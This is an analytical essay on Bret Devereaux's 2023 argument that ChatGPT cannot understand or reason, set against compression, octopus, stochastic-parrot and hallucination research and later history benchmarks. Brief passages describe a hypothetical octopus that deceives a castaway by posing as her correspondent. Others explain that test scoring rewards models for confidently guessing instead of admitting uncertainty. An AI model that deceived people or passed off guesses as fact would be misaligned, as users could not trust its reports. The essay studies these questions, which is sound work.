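# Bret Devereaux's claim that large language models do not understand or reason

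## What Devereaux claimed in 2023 and what he tested

Large language models are neural networks that developers train on a great deal of text to predict the next piece of text. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that gave the general public access to such a model, and people have argued ever since about whether it understands what it writes. Bret Devereaux, a historian of the ancient world and of warfare who teaches at university level, gave an early and unusually concrete argument that it does not. He published it on 17 February 2023 in *Collections: On ChatGPT* (Devereaux, 2023), a post on his blog *A Collection of Unmitigated Pedantry* (ACOUP), after students had begun handing him assignments that ChatGPT had produced.

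### How OpenAI trained ChatGPT

A language model takes text, cut into tokens (words or fragments of words), and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program then picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

The probabilities come from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Developers run the network over a huge collection of existing text and, after each batch of predictions, adjust its numerical weights to make the actual next tokens more probable. They usually measure error as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. For example, suppose the text is "World War I started in 1914" and the year is a single token. The model's error on the year is about 0.1 if it gave 1914 a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if it gave 1914 a probability of 0.01. Pretraining lowers the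 average error across the whole collection.

Pretraining teaches a network to continue text, which is different from answering questions, so OpenAI had human trainers write prompts with suitable answers and trained the network on those too (supervised fine-tuning). Trainers also ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt from best to worst. A second network, the reward model, learned from these rankings to score answers, and OpenAI then adjusted the chatbot towards high scores. Devereaux covers these stages briefly. He puts the training text at a reported 570 gigabytes, apparently with nothing later than 2021, and says he could not find OpenAI being open about its contents. It matters to his argument that pretraining supplied only text and that the ratings then favoured answers the trainers liked, which were not necessarily true.

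### The argument

Devereaux begins by arguing that training collects and refines only information about how words appear in relation to each other, meaning how often they appear together, how closely, and in what positions. This information includes no definitions and no link from a word to its referent, the thing in the world it stands for. It also doesn't include a copy of the training text. He compares the model to something that has read every book in a great library once, distilled the statistical relationships between the words, and "then burned the library".

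According to Devereaux, ChatGPT has no facts, so it does not know that water makes you wet. It encodes only that "water" and "wet" tend to appear together and that people write that one makes you the other. Similarly, it can give the correct date for the start of World War I because the war's name, the year 1914 and various words for starting cluster in its training text. It produces wrong answers in the same way, and they sound just as confident.

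A program without facts has nothing to check its output against, so an invented book, Devereaux writes, is no more or less real to ChatGPT than an actual one. He dislikes the word "hallucination", the usual term for a false or invented statement that a model gives as fact. A hallucination is a distortion of perception, so anyone who uses the word assumes there is a mind that perceives. In his view, nothing has gone wrong inside the program when it cites a book that does not exist, because it has only put words together in a probable order, as it always does.

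Devereaux's argument relies largely on an inference from what the network received to what it now contains. Few dispute that it received only sequences of words. But learning to predict those sequences well might lead a network to build up something that works like a stock of facts, and Devereaux asserts that it doesn't more than he argues for it. A commenter on ACOUP's *Collections* raised this objection, suggesting that when prediction is hard enough, the most efficient way to predict text might be to represent the things the text is about.

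Devereaux himself raises a related objection, that linking words in the right way may be a kind of knowing. He replies that there are major differences, though he numbers only one, which is that human minds assess their own associations. People can think of an answer and see at once that it can't be right, or notice that they don't know and look it up. He thinks they can do this partly because they can compare words with the things they refer to. When most people hear "wool blanket", they think of related words but also remember how actual blankets look, feel and smell.

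That reply confuses an ability with a fact about personal history. Researchers can test whether a program notices that an answer is shaky, but no test score will change whether it has ever touched a blanket. The blanket is also a better example for the argument than the outbreak of war in 1914, which hardly anyone alive could remember. Historians learned about that war mostly from texts, which are also the source of most of what anyone knows about the Roman legions. One could answer on Devereaux's behalf that historians compare documents, and that they learned what a year or an army is by living in a world that has them. I think that is a fair answer, but it means accepting that the connection between a word and what it refers to is often indirect.

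The rest of his argument is about essays, which he defines as asserting a truth about something outside themselves and assembling evidence for it. The writer has to observe the subject, draw a conclusion, organise the evidence to show its logical connections, and communicate the result. He judges ChatGPT entirely incapable of observing and concluding, incompetent at organising, and able only to communicate, usually less well than a trained writer. In his view, it can remix what others wrote, but does so poorly. Here he borrows from the science fiction author Ted Chiang, whose comparison of ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web Willison (2023) had called brilliant the week before.

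Devereaux uses "analysis" to mean reaching a conclusion that nobody has considered, or one about a new problem. For example, he asks students in his survey course on what basis we call Alexander "great", and whether that basis is sound. They have to decide what greatness is before they can decide whether conquering a great deal and then failing to administer it qualifies. He grants that a classroom essay isn't meant to be original, but he assigns it as practice for problems that are new.

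### The two tests

Devereaux had ChatGPT produce a number of responses, to see what a cheating student would get, and he discusses two at length.

In one test, Devereaux asked ChatGPT how Edward Luttwak's *Grand Strategy of the Roman Empire* and Benjamin Isaac's *The Limits of Empire* are related. He calls this question almost trivially easy. Isaac wrote his book as an explicit rebuttal of Luttwak's, arguing that Rome had no grand strategy because the Romans could not conceive of strategy in that way. A Google search quickly leads to a 1990 review by David Potter whose first paragraph presents Isaac's book as a challenge to Luttwak. ChatGPT returned a description of each book, with Isaac's core argument mostly missing, and the remark that the two "intersect in some ways".

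He reads this as a failure of comprehension. He argues that the training text must have contained the information, since ChatGPT could describe the books, and that the task required only recognising a statement already there, not analysis. But ChatGPT could have produced a vague description from a publisher's blurb, which might not have mentioned Luttwak. In a note to the ACOUP post, he says he is "pretty sure" that the training text included the BMCR, an open-access source of reviews, but cannot be completely confident.

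In another note, Devereaux describes a follow-up. He considers E. Wheeler, who published a two-part article in 1993, the most influential of Isaac's critics. ChatGPT could not give Wheeler's criticisms, and when he asked for Isaac's most prominent critics, it listed four scholars who had reviewed the book but have no particular part in the debate. Devereaux attributed the earlier wrong answer to a lack of understanding, but he attributes this one to the training text, which he supposes did not include Wheeler. Without a list of the texts OpenAI had used, an outsider had no good way to tell which explanation applied to which answer.

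The comparison with Google is also a little uneven, because a person with a search engine can open the review, while ChatGPT had to answer from its weights alone. A historian who had read neither book and had no internet connection would do no better on the question, though ideally they would admit that they didn't know.

For the other test he asked for an essay on "the causes of Roman military success in the third and second centuries BCE", a mainstream topic near the centre of his field. He knew the free version would run out of tokens, but he requested 8,000 words to see how it would plan a long piece. It planned a short essay instead, with a first instalment of 224 words, and he had to prompt it twice more before it had covered everything announced in its introduction. He then annotated the result claim by claim.

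| Devereaux's verdict | Claims | Share of 38 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 7 | 18% |
| Badly distorted | 7 | 18% |
| Simply wrong | 24 | 63% |

Devereaux would not have passed it. He writes that he would probably have called the student in if a research paper had contained three or four such errors.

The essay is good evidence that the free ChatGPT of early 2023 could produce fluent but mostly false text on a standard topic. Devereaux knew the subject professionally, and even if a more lenient grader had accepted all seven distorted claims, only 14 of 38 (37%) would have been right. But one essay can't establish ChatGPT's error rate on history in general, let alone another model's. The same prompt on another day would have produced a different text. Devereaux graded it alone, knowing that ChatGPT had written it, and had no student essay to compare it with. He also says that the exact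 count will vary, since it depends on where one claim stops and the next begins.

Devereaux's test is weaker evidence about analysis, because he counted facts. The best observation about the analysis came from a reader in the ACOUP comments, who noticed that the essay explained Rome's victories almost entirely in terms of Rome. Winning a war depends on being better than the opponent at whatever matters in that war, so an explanation also has to cover the Gauls, Carthaginians and Macedonians who lost. An essay could get all 38 facts right and still leave that out.

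### Three claims of different reach

The post contains at least three claims, and they do not stand or fall together.

Devereaux's most modest claim is that ChatGPT, in February 2023, made up sources, got a routine essay mostly wrong, and missed the point of a well-known scholarly dispute. ChatGPT's outputs are enough to settle this claim, and the ones he presents support it. When he sets out the limits of his post, this is the only claim he says he is making. The post concerns "the capabilities of ChatGPT in its current form", and he declines to predict what machine learning may bring. He admits that he does not understand the computer science behind the program, and claims only to be "a fully qualified end user".

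Yet he also writes that ChatGPT is "incapable of knowing anything at all", a claim about what such a system can know, regardless of its output. Test results are hard to use as evidence for or against this claim, because Devereaux allows that ChatGPT can give the right year for the start of the war but denies that this is knowledge. If he discounts correct answers, wrong ones can't be strong evidence for his claim, so his case has to rest on how the model was made and what is inside it. But he is not consistent about this, since he also says that a human who understands the words in the question about Luttwak and Isaac could answer it immediately, whereas ChatGPT cannot because it doesn't understand them. On that reasoning, a model without understanding should fail such questions, and a later model that answered them reliably would be a problem for him.

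Devereaux's most far-reaching claim is that gradual improvement will not enable ChatGPT to analyse or verify. He argues that these abilities lie outside its structure and anything its training procedures will train, much as making phone calls lies outside the structure of an electric can-opener. Improving a can-opener step by step only produces a better can-opener. He thinks a system that observes, analyses and reaches conclusions would probably have to be an entirely new sort of machine.

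In his other, gentler comparison, Devereaux likens AI engineers to alchemists. Alchemists trying to turn lead into gold discovered a good deal of chemistry, but no chemical reaction could have done it, because it requires removing three protons from each lead atom. They had no way of knowing this, since they did not know what made an element different from a compound. Devereaux suggests that AI engineers are similarly building ever more convincing imitations of a mind without knowing what a mind is, and that this approach may never produce one. A reader at ACOUP objected that gold has an exact definition, 79 protons, while "mind" has none, so a good enough imitation might be a mind. Another replied that this objection assumes the point in dispute, that engineers can duplicate something so complex without understanding it.

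The two comparisons support different conclusions. Comparing ChatGPT to a can-opener implies that improvement is hopeless, while comparing its makers to alchemists implies that nobody can yet say. The second seems closer to Devereaux's considered view. He writes that the problem of invented facts "may well be solved", and that the present research may turn out to be how people learn what a mind is. He doubts only that success is certain. On whether a machine that can observe and analyse is possible with the computing power of the time, he writes, "I rather suspect it is".

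He also leaves open what would count as a new machine. A larger network with the same training is plainly an improved can-opener rather than a new machine, but a language model that can search the web, or one trained further by rewarding correct answers, is much harder to classify. Because he ties the limit to the training procedures that produced ChatGPT, a defender of his claim could treat a success by either model as the work of the new machine he asked for, while a critic could treat it as the gradual improvement he thought would not be enough.

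OpenAI released its next major model, GPT-4, less than a month after the post. Devereaux's blog, ACOUP, has stayed with history. Its posts in the last months of 2025 were largely about Greek hoplites, with one on 7 November about the Roman strategy debate, which he had asked ChatGPT about. Devereaux (2026) spent much of the spring on Carthaginian armies, and his summer posts covered pre-modern armies for people who invent fictional worlds. None of these posts has a title about AI, though some may mention it in passing. The 2023 post gives his opinion of ChatGPT that February, and it would be unfair to quote it as his opinion of later models.

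## Arguments from how the models are trained

Devereaux infers what a network contains from the data its developers trained it on. Other writers have argued for that inference more carefully, including Ted Chiang, from whom Devereaux takes the word "lossy".

### Chiang on compression

*ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (Chiang, 2023) opens with the example of a faulty photocopier. In 2013, workers at a German construction company copied a floor plan with three rooms of 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres. On the copy, all three rooms were labelled 14.13. The machine saved space by storing similar-looking patches of an image only once, and it had stored one label for all three rooms. This kind of compression is lossy, meaning that the restored file only approximates the original. People can usually recognize a lossy copy by its blur, but the wrong numbers on this one were readable.

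Chiang thinks ChatGPT is much like a copy of all the text on the web compressed to a hundredth of its size. Such a copy can't keep the wording, so it stores statistical regularities and reproduces the gist of a page in new words. With 99% of the original gone, the program has to estimate what is missing from what lies on either side of the gap, and some of its estimates will be false. Readers can detect the false ones only by comparing them with the original. Chiang adds that paraphrase makes the program look cleverer than it is, because people assume that a student who rephrases a text has understood it.

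Devereaux uses this half of the essay. In the other half, Chiang considers whether understanding text might be the best way to compress it. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter believes something like this, and has offered a prize since 2006 for compressing a gigabyte of Wikipedia without loss. Chiang's example is a file of a million sums. The smallest version of that file would probably be a calculator program, which would also correctly answer sums that were never in the file.

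So compression doesn't rule out understanding, and Chiang has to check how much GPT-3, the model behind ChatGPT, understood. It added and subtracted two-digit numbers almost perfectly, but its accuracy fell to 10% with five-digit numbers, and its mistakes suggested that it wasn't carrying the 1. He concludes that it had only a superficial approximation of arithmetic. That conclusion is about one model and may not hold for a better one. Chiang also notes that most of the sums GPT-3 got right appear nowhere on the web. This is a problem for Devereaux's claim that ChatGPT can't reach a conclusion unless its training text draws it "in as many words".

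Chiang also said that his comparison to lossy compression would no longer hold if a model's output became good enough to train new models on, since a JPEG gets worse each time someone resaves it. Developers now train models this way. In January 2025, for example, the Chinese company DeepSeek released small models that it had trained on text from its larger model R1. A defender of the comparison could reply that DeepSeek filtered the text first, partly by checking answers, and that the checking added information.

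### The octopus

Chiang thinks a good enough model could settle the matter. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University, argue in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding, 2020) that no amount of text would be enough for a model to understand language. Their paper followed a long argument on Twitter in 2018, which the essay *To Dissect an Octopus* describes.

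Bender and Koller use "form" for anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They define meaning as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is a communicative intent that people can use *e* to evoke, such as getting someone to open a window. Understanding *e* means working out *i*. A model that learns only to predict strings receives the expressions without the intents, so Bender and Koller conclude that it has no way to learn how the two match up.

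They illustrate this with a story. A and B, both fluent in English, are alone on separate desert islands and telegraph each other through an underwater cable. O, a very intelligent octopus, taps the cable. He knows no English and has never seen the islands, but he is excellent at spotting statistical patterns, and in time he can predict how B will answer A. He also notices that some words appear in similar contexts.

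One day O feels lonely, so he cuts the cable and answers A himself, posing as B. He manages small talk, which only has to be coherent. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks of it. O doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, but B often answered similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so O writes that. A may accept the answer, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Later, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. O can't help, and A would discover the deception if she survived the attack. When Bender and Koller prompted GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, with a similar plea, one of its completions included advice to take a stick and punch the bear.

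The story is convincing partly because O has read so little. Two castaways would rarely discuss bears, whereas text on the web includes survival guides, physics textbooks and accounts of bear attacks. Bender and Koller answer that the amount of text doesn't matter, because people always have new things to say and O would need to memorise infinitely many replies. But this assumes O must either memorise replies or understand them in Bender and Koller's sense. He might instead work out new replies from patterns he has generalised.

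Bender and Koller also consider a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and then asked to run a program. This seems impossible to learn from the code alone, which doesn't include the program's output. Colleagues pointed out that GitHub also has unit tests, which specify what a piece of code should return for a given input. Bender and Koller accept that a model could learn some meaning from these tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. It isn't obvious why developers would need to do this. If a line of a test specifies that a function returns 5 when given 2 and 3, a model will predict the 5 better if it can compute it. Ordinary prose also contains many questions with their answers and causes with their effects.

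Bender and Koller also cite evidence from children. Dutch children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it. Infants learning English picked up Mandarin sound distinctions from a live speaker but not from television or radio. This suggests that people need shared attention to learn a language, though a system with far more text might learn one in another way.

Their argument covers only systems that learn purely by predicting strings. They allow that a model could learn some meaning from text paired with pictures, or from pairs of sentences whose relationship people have labelled. ChatGPT was therefore not purely a string predictor even in 2023, since its trainers had ranked its answers. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) uses this point to criticize the phrase "stochastic parrot", which it says described plain next-token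 models that are nothing like today's.

### The stochastic parrots paper

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which defines a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, according to how likely they are to combine and without reference to meaning.

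Most of the paper is about environmental and other harms. It cites an estimate that training one translation model, including an automated search for its design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. It also argues that text from the internet overrepresents dominant viewpoints, and that developers shouldn't collect more data than they can document. Bender (2025) listed risks of this kind when she summarised the paper in lecture slides.

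The definition supports the paper's argument about harm, because people read meaning into fluent text and may act on it. In one case, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them". But fluent errors are dangerous whether or not the software understands anything, and much of the paper would therefore hold even if the definition were wrong.

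Just before the definition, Bender and colleagues write that a model's text is not grounded in communicative intent or in "any model of the world", and can't be, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. That may be a good reason to deny that the model intends to communicate, but it is a poor one for denying that it has a model of the world. Someone who read other people's letters for years could learn a great deal about the world without ever writing to anyone.

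### What could count against the critics

Bender and Devereaux reach similar conclusions, but evidence could weaken Devereaux's case more easily because he also treats ChatGPT's errors as a sign that it doesn't understand. Bender's central argument is about the training data and would apply even to a model that made no mistakes. Bender and Koller admit that their argument would seem to be contradicted if software learned to translate accurately between two languages from unpaired texts, but they suggest that accurate translation may not require understanding.

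An argument that holds however well models perform can't predict what they will be unable to do. Bender and Koller do make such predictions. They expect O to fail eventually, and after GPT-2 completed "Three plus five equals" with seven, six and ten, they thought the task was beyond "any pure LM". GPT-3 also learned by predicting text, and by Chiang's account it was already reliable on two-digit sums. Bender and colleagues also use failures as evidence. They cite experiments in which researchers removed superficial cues from a test. In one case, the score of BERT, a Google model, fell back to chance.

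Bender has not softened her position. In her encyclopedia article in *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) suggests that what testers call "reasoning" may be their own interpretation of a system that models how word forms are distributed. She adds that claims about capabilities rest on finite tests, with no theory of how the system gets its answers. The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'* reports a lecture in which she said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared it to a Magic 8 Ball. Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with a model that almost always adds two-digit numbers correctly. Perhaps she means that next-token training doesn't optimize for truth, so true answers are only a by-product, though they can still be reliable. In August 2026, Bender (2026) promoted a newsletter about leaving the "middle ground" for firm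 resistance to AI.

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, has recently focused more on the companies. In October 2026 the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 (The Paper) interviewed her under a headline about not letting "runaway models" excuse companies from responsibility. *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026) introduces a podcast in which Gebru explains what language models are and argues that AI data centers do great environmental damage and aren't really necessary.

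Ray and Guest (2026), in *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, fault people who use the "stochastic parrot" analogy only to counter hype, and people who revise their criticism whenever models improve. They think the debate should be about the sense in which the models work, and at whose cost. Salvaggio (2026) calls the analogy increasingly contested and notes that Bender and her co-author Margaret Mitchell both published updates on it in 2026.

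### From word statistics to what a network contains

Could a network trained on word statistics contain anything else? It helps to ask what storing the statistics would take. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, roughly the size of GPT-3's, the number of possible 20-token passages is

50,000²⁰ = 5²⁰ × 10⁸⁰ ≈ 10⁹⁴.

In their 2020 paper on GPT-3, Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI reported that its training datasets totaled about 499 billion tokens. The training text could therefore contain at most about 5 × 10¹¹ different 20-token passages, one starting at each token. Most of the 10⁹⁴ possible passages of that length are gibberish, but even if a writer had only ten sensible choices for each token, there would be 10²⁰ sensible passages, about 200 million times as many as the training text could hold.

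A table of counts would have no entry for most of the passages that people type. Older language models did use such tables, usually for sequences of five words or fewer, and the short sequences caused errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "She lost it and was completely out of", which should continue with "her mind", and "He lost it and was completely out of", which should continue with "his mind". A model that uses only the previous two words has the same input, "out of", in both cases, so it has to be wrong at least half the time. The amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of previous words a model uses.

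So a network that predicts long passages well must compute its predictions from something more compact than a table. It can't just be looking up or pasting together passages it has seen. This doesn't prove that the network understands anything, or that what it computes has to do with the world. A straight line fitted to some points also gives predictions for new cases without understanding them. The network might rely on a great many shallow rules about grammar and style.

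The calculation shows that the phrase "only word statistics" can be misleading. If the phrase covers anything that outputs probabilities for the next token, it also covers a calculator that completes "245 + 821 =", so it excludes nothing of interest. It could instead mean that the network has no internal representations of numbers, places or events. That is a claim about the network's mechanism, and settling it requires looking inside the network rather than at the training data.

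### Philosophical replies

Even if a network contained something like concepts, a critic could say that its words aren't about anything. Devereaux writes that ChatGPT's words "in a sense" mean nothing.

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), reply that much of a word's meaning comes from the role its concept plays among other concepts. Reference can't be the whole of meaning, since "unicorn" means something although there are no unicorns, and "morning star" and "evening star" differ in meaning although both refer to Venus. If meaning depends on how a model's internal states relate to each other, nobody can tell from the training data alone whether the model has it.

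A critic can answer that a system of relations can be complete without being connected to anything outside it. Everything people write about left and right would read the same in a mirror-image world, so a reader with no body and no pictures couldn't tell which side was which. This seems right, but it is a much smaller gap than knowing nothing, since such a reader could still work out that someone who turns left twice is facing the other way.

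In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a model's words may refer to things in the world. They draw on a tradition in which what a word refers to depends on its history in a community and not only on what is in the speaker's head. The philosopher Hilary Putnam said he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" referred to elms because others in his community could. The words in a model's training text also come from people who had dealings with elms, and Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this may be enough for the model's "elm" to refer to elms.

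Critics can object that inheriting a word takes more than repeating it. Saul Kripke, who developed the same tradition, thought that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it for whatever the previous speaker meant, and whether a model intends anything is part of the dispute. On this account, speakers can also refer to things they know very little about, as Putnam did with elms, so the reply may show that ChatGPT's words have meaning without showing that it could analyse anything.

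John Searle's Chinese Room (1980) is an older argument that no computer program understands anything. In it, someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers written Chinese questions by following rulebooks, so well that people outside take them for a Chinese speaker. Searle says this person doesn't understand Chinese, and neither does a computer following rules. Unlike Bender and Koller, he grants that the conversation could be perfect, so no test of the answers could refute him.

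Functionalists, who hold that a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role, answer that the person in Searle's Chinese room is only one part of the system. The whole room might understand Chinese, just as a brain can understand it though no single neuron does. Searle replied that the person could memorise the rulebooks and do everything in their head, and still not understand a word. Functionalists say the person would then be running a second system whose understanding the person couldn't report.

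Bender rejects the comparison with brains. In her encyclopedia article, she points out that people once described the nervous system in terms of hydraulic machinery and later of pianos, and she regards the computer as another such metaphor. In lecture slides, Bender (2026) also objects to the argument that language models are like Deafblind people, who form concepts without sight or hearing. She finds it dehumanising and says its proponent can't show that models have inner lives or relationships. But functionalism doesn't depend on either comparison, and the flaws of earlier metaphors don't prove that the computer metaphor is bad.

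### Invented facts

Devereaux remarks that a program that invents a citation is working as built. Kalai and colleagues, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, partly support him. They asked an open model three times for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew the date, and got three different wrong dates. They argue that pretraining would lead to such errors even if every statement in the training text were true.

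Their proof compares generating statements with sorting them. Take a set of statements, half of them valid and half random errors, and use the model's own probabilities to sort them, counting a statement as valid if its probability is above a certain threshold. Then, roughly,

rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × rate of sorting mistakes,

minus two corrections that are usually small. If the sorting goes wrong 10% of the time, at least about 20% of what the model generates will be false. Birthdays are especially hard to sort because they follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

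None of this depends on whether words have referents. In the earlier mathematical framework that Kalai and colleagues build on, a "fact" is any statement that the source of the training documents could produce (*Innovation*, 2026). A model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even if the statement is true. This fits Devereaux's view that the program doesn't check its words against reality. But a person who had to answer from the same documents would also have to guess any birthdays that weren't in them.

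Devereaux also thinks that fixing the problem will probably take an entirely new sort of machine, but Kalai and colleagues disagree. They point out that a question-and-answer database with a calculator attached would never hallucinate if it output "I don't know" whenever it had no answer. Such a machine would, if anything, understand less than ChatGPT, so inventing facts is not a good measure of understanding. They also reproduce OpenAI's results showing that GPT-4, before its later training, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. For example, about 70% of the answers to which it gave a probability of 70% were right. A network can therefore carry information about how reliable its answers are, which Devereaux thought ChatGPT lacked.

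Kalai and colleagues argue that models rarely say "I don't know" because of how tests are scored. Suppose a model's best guess has a 20% chance of being right, and that a correct answer earns one point and "I don't know" earns nothing. If wrong answers lose no points, guessing earns 0.2 points on average, so the model scores better by guessing. If a wrong answer loses one point, guessing earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, so the model scores better by saying "I don't know". A penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) points makes guessing worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above *t*, which is 50% for a one-point penalty and 90% for a nine-point penalty. Nine of the ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so training a model to score well on them trains it to guess.

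## Tests of what later models can do

Devereaux denied that ChatGPT could analyse a subject, check a claim or do more than remix other people's writing. Researchers can test later models on all three abilities, but those models differ from the ChatGPT of February 2023 in ways that matter to his argument.

### Search and reasoning models

Many models can now look things up. Developers train them to write search requests in a fixed format. When a model writes one, an ordinary program runs the search and adds the results to the text the model is reading. The model then continues predicting from that text. A model with search could read Potter's review before answering a question about Luttwak and Isaac.

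Developers have also built reasoning models, which are language models trained further, largely by rewarding correct answers, to write out intermediate steps before they answer. DeepSeek described one version of this training in January 2025. It took a pretrained model and repeated these steps:

1. Give the model a problem whose answer a program can check, usually in mathematics or coding.
2. Have the model produce a group of attempts, each with its working and a final answer.
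3. Give an attempt one point if its final answer is right and none if it is wrong. (A smaller reward covers layout. Nobody marks the working.)
4. Subtract the group's average score from each attempt's score and divide by the group's standard deviation.
5. Adjust the weights to make the tokens in above-average attempts more probable and those in below-average attempts less probable.

For example, if 4 of 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training this way raised the score of DeepSeek's model R1-Zero on a hard American mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%. The model's written working also grew longer, and it began going back over earlier steps, although DeepSeek had given it no examples of this.

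A reasoning model still starts with pretraining and still writes by predicting one token at a time, but a later stage of training rewards text that ends in a right answer, whether or not people would have been likely to write it. No program can mark an essay on whether Alexander deserves to be called "great", so it's not obvious how far the gains from this training should carry over to history.

### History tests

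In *Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)* (2024), Hauser, Kondor and colleagues turned 36,000 entries from Seshat, a scholarly databank, into multiple-choice questions. The entries cover about 600 past societies. One question is whether Bronze Age Latium had shields, and the options are present, inferred present, inferred absent and absent. The correct answer therefore depends on how direct the evidence is as well as what it suggests.

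Seven models scored between 33.6% and 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. These scores average a model's accuracy on each of the four possible answers, so a model can't gain by always choosing the most common one. The best was GPT-4 Turbo, which had scored 95.8% on a standard test of high-school world history. Maria del Rio-Chanona, one of the researchers, concluded in PsyPost's *AI models struggle with expert-level global history knowledge* that models lack the depth of understanding that advanced history requires. None of the seven was a reasoning model, and the survey *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) describes reasoning models as still largely untested in history.

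Some newer tests do include them. *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced ProHist-Bench, a set of 400 questions about the examinations that selected China's officials for some 1,300 years. Historians wrote the questions and 10,891 scoring criteria, about 27 per question. Another language model decides which criteria an answer meets, and its decisions correlated at 0.77 with those of historians. The score is the percentage of available points earned, after subtracting penalties for faults such as invented sources.

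The best of 18 models scored 28 on the main tasks, and nine scored below 15. About 20 history professors and doctoral students also took the test. Without references they averaged 29, roughly the same as the top models, which scored about 34. With references the historians reached 61, far above the models. Gao and colleagues also gave the models passages from Chinese Wikipedia, which didn't reliably help, but that is a poor substitute for a research library.

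The scores also depended on the instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 13 with the standard prompt and 26 with instructions to cover what happened, why, when, where, how and who was involved, and to list rival views. With the standard prompt, it evidently lost many points for leaving out things it could have included. The most persistent weakness was connecting different scholars' views. Most models met between 2% and 12% of the criteria for this, and the best met 23%. Devereaux was testing a similar skill with Luttwak and Isaac.

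Results on a school exam were very different. *Lost in Historical Time?* (Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the Polish school-leaving exams in history from 2023 to 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.2%, while human candidates averaged 44.1%. The exams and official answers are online, so the models may have seen them in training, although scores varied only modestly between the older and newer exams.

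In one question, six of the eight models worked out the order of some sources by comparing what the sources described, when they should have considered who wrote them and in what circumstances. Trzoss and colleagues call this treating sources as evidence about the world rather than as historical documents. When an essay topic called for arguing against a thesis, GPT-5.4 failed to do so in two thirds of its attempts. Yet essays that took the wrong side averaged 14.68 points out of 15, compared with 14.69 for those that took the right one. Devereaux wants an essay to assemble evidence for a truth, and these marks don't show that a model can do that.

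In *Benchmarking as Source Criticism*, Hutchinson (2026) compares five history benchmarks and finds that scores fall sharply when tests require open-ended answers instead of multiple choice, and when they cover global instead of Western history. He concludes that current models cannot reason historically. The Polish exam results suggest that open-ended questions alone don't cause the drop, but the mistakes about sources fit his conclusion well.

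*Want to AI proof your degree?* (2026), a historian's post on the group blog Frog in Well, objects that ProHist-Bench and HiST-LLM don't test historical work at all, because historians choose questions, find sources and decide what those sources can show. The post compares asking for the characteristics of the examination system under the Yuan dynasty to an undergraduate exam set by "a rather dull teacher". It also disputes one of HiST-LLM's answers, which counts ritual mutilation as present in late sixteenth-century Japan because of a mound of ears taken in a war. If the objection is right, neither low scores on these tests nor high scores on the Polish exam show whether models can do history.

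### Historians who use the models

Some historians have tested models on their own material. Benjamin Breen, a historian at UC Santa Cruz, published three tests in January 2025 in Res Obscura's *The leading AI models are now good historians*. GPT-4o transcribed a sixteenth-century Italian text with about half a dozen small errors. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 then read a page of a Mexican medical manuscript from the 1770s. It misread "physical" as "poetic", but pointed out an object on the chest of a drawn figure that Breen hadn't noticed. o1 suggested the object was a heart or medallion, while Breen suspects it is a portable medicine chest.

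For the third test, Breen gave o1 his notes on the psychologist William James and the statistician Francis Galton and asked for bold new arguments. o1 offered eight, including a reading of James as a theorist of privacy. Breen at first thought they were close to his own level, but then decided that a class of graduate students would have come up with much the same ideas. That is much better than ChatGPT did in 2023, but it doesn't meet Devereaux's definition of analysis, which requires an original conclusion.

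In September 2025 Cameron Blevins, a digital historian, asked ChatGPT for an essay on scholarship about the American state in the American West, his specialism. His *Generative AI and History in 2025* reports that ChatGPT searched for six minutes and wrote 7,000 words, with no glaring mistakes or invented citations. He thought the essay was in some respects better than those he wrote as a doctoral student. Devereaux had found only 7 correct claims out of 38 in the essay he graded, though it was on a different topic and came from a model without search. The sourcing in Blevins's essay was less impressive, and for one article ChatGPT cited a blog post that excerpted another post, which summarised a discussion of the article.

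Blevins also describes a test by the historian Mark Humphries, who gave Google's Gemini 3 a merchant's ledger from 1758. One entry records a loaf of sugar, the figure 145, a price of 1 shilling 4 pence and a total of 19 shillings 1 penny. Gemini read 145 as 14 pounds 5 ounces. The arithmetic confirms this, since at 16 pence a pound,

14 5/16 × 16 = 229 pence = 19 shillings 1 penny.

Several readings of "145" look plausible, and Gemini used the price and the total to choose among them, which is a small piece of verification.

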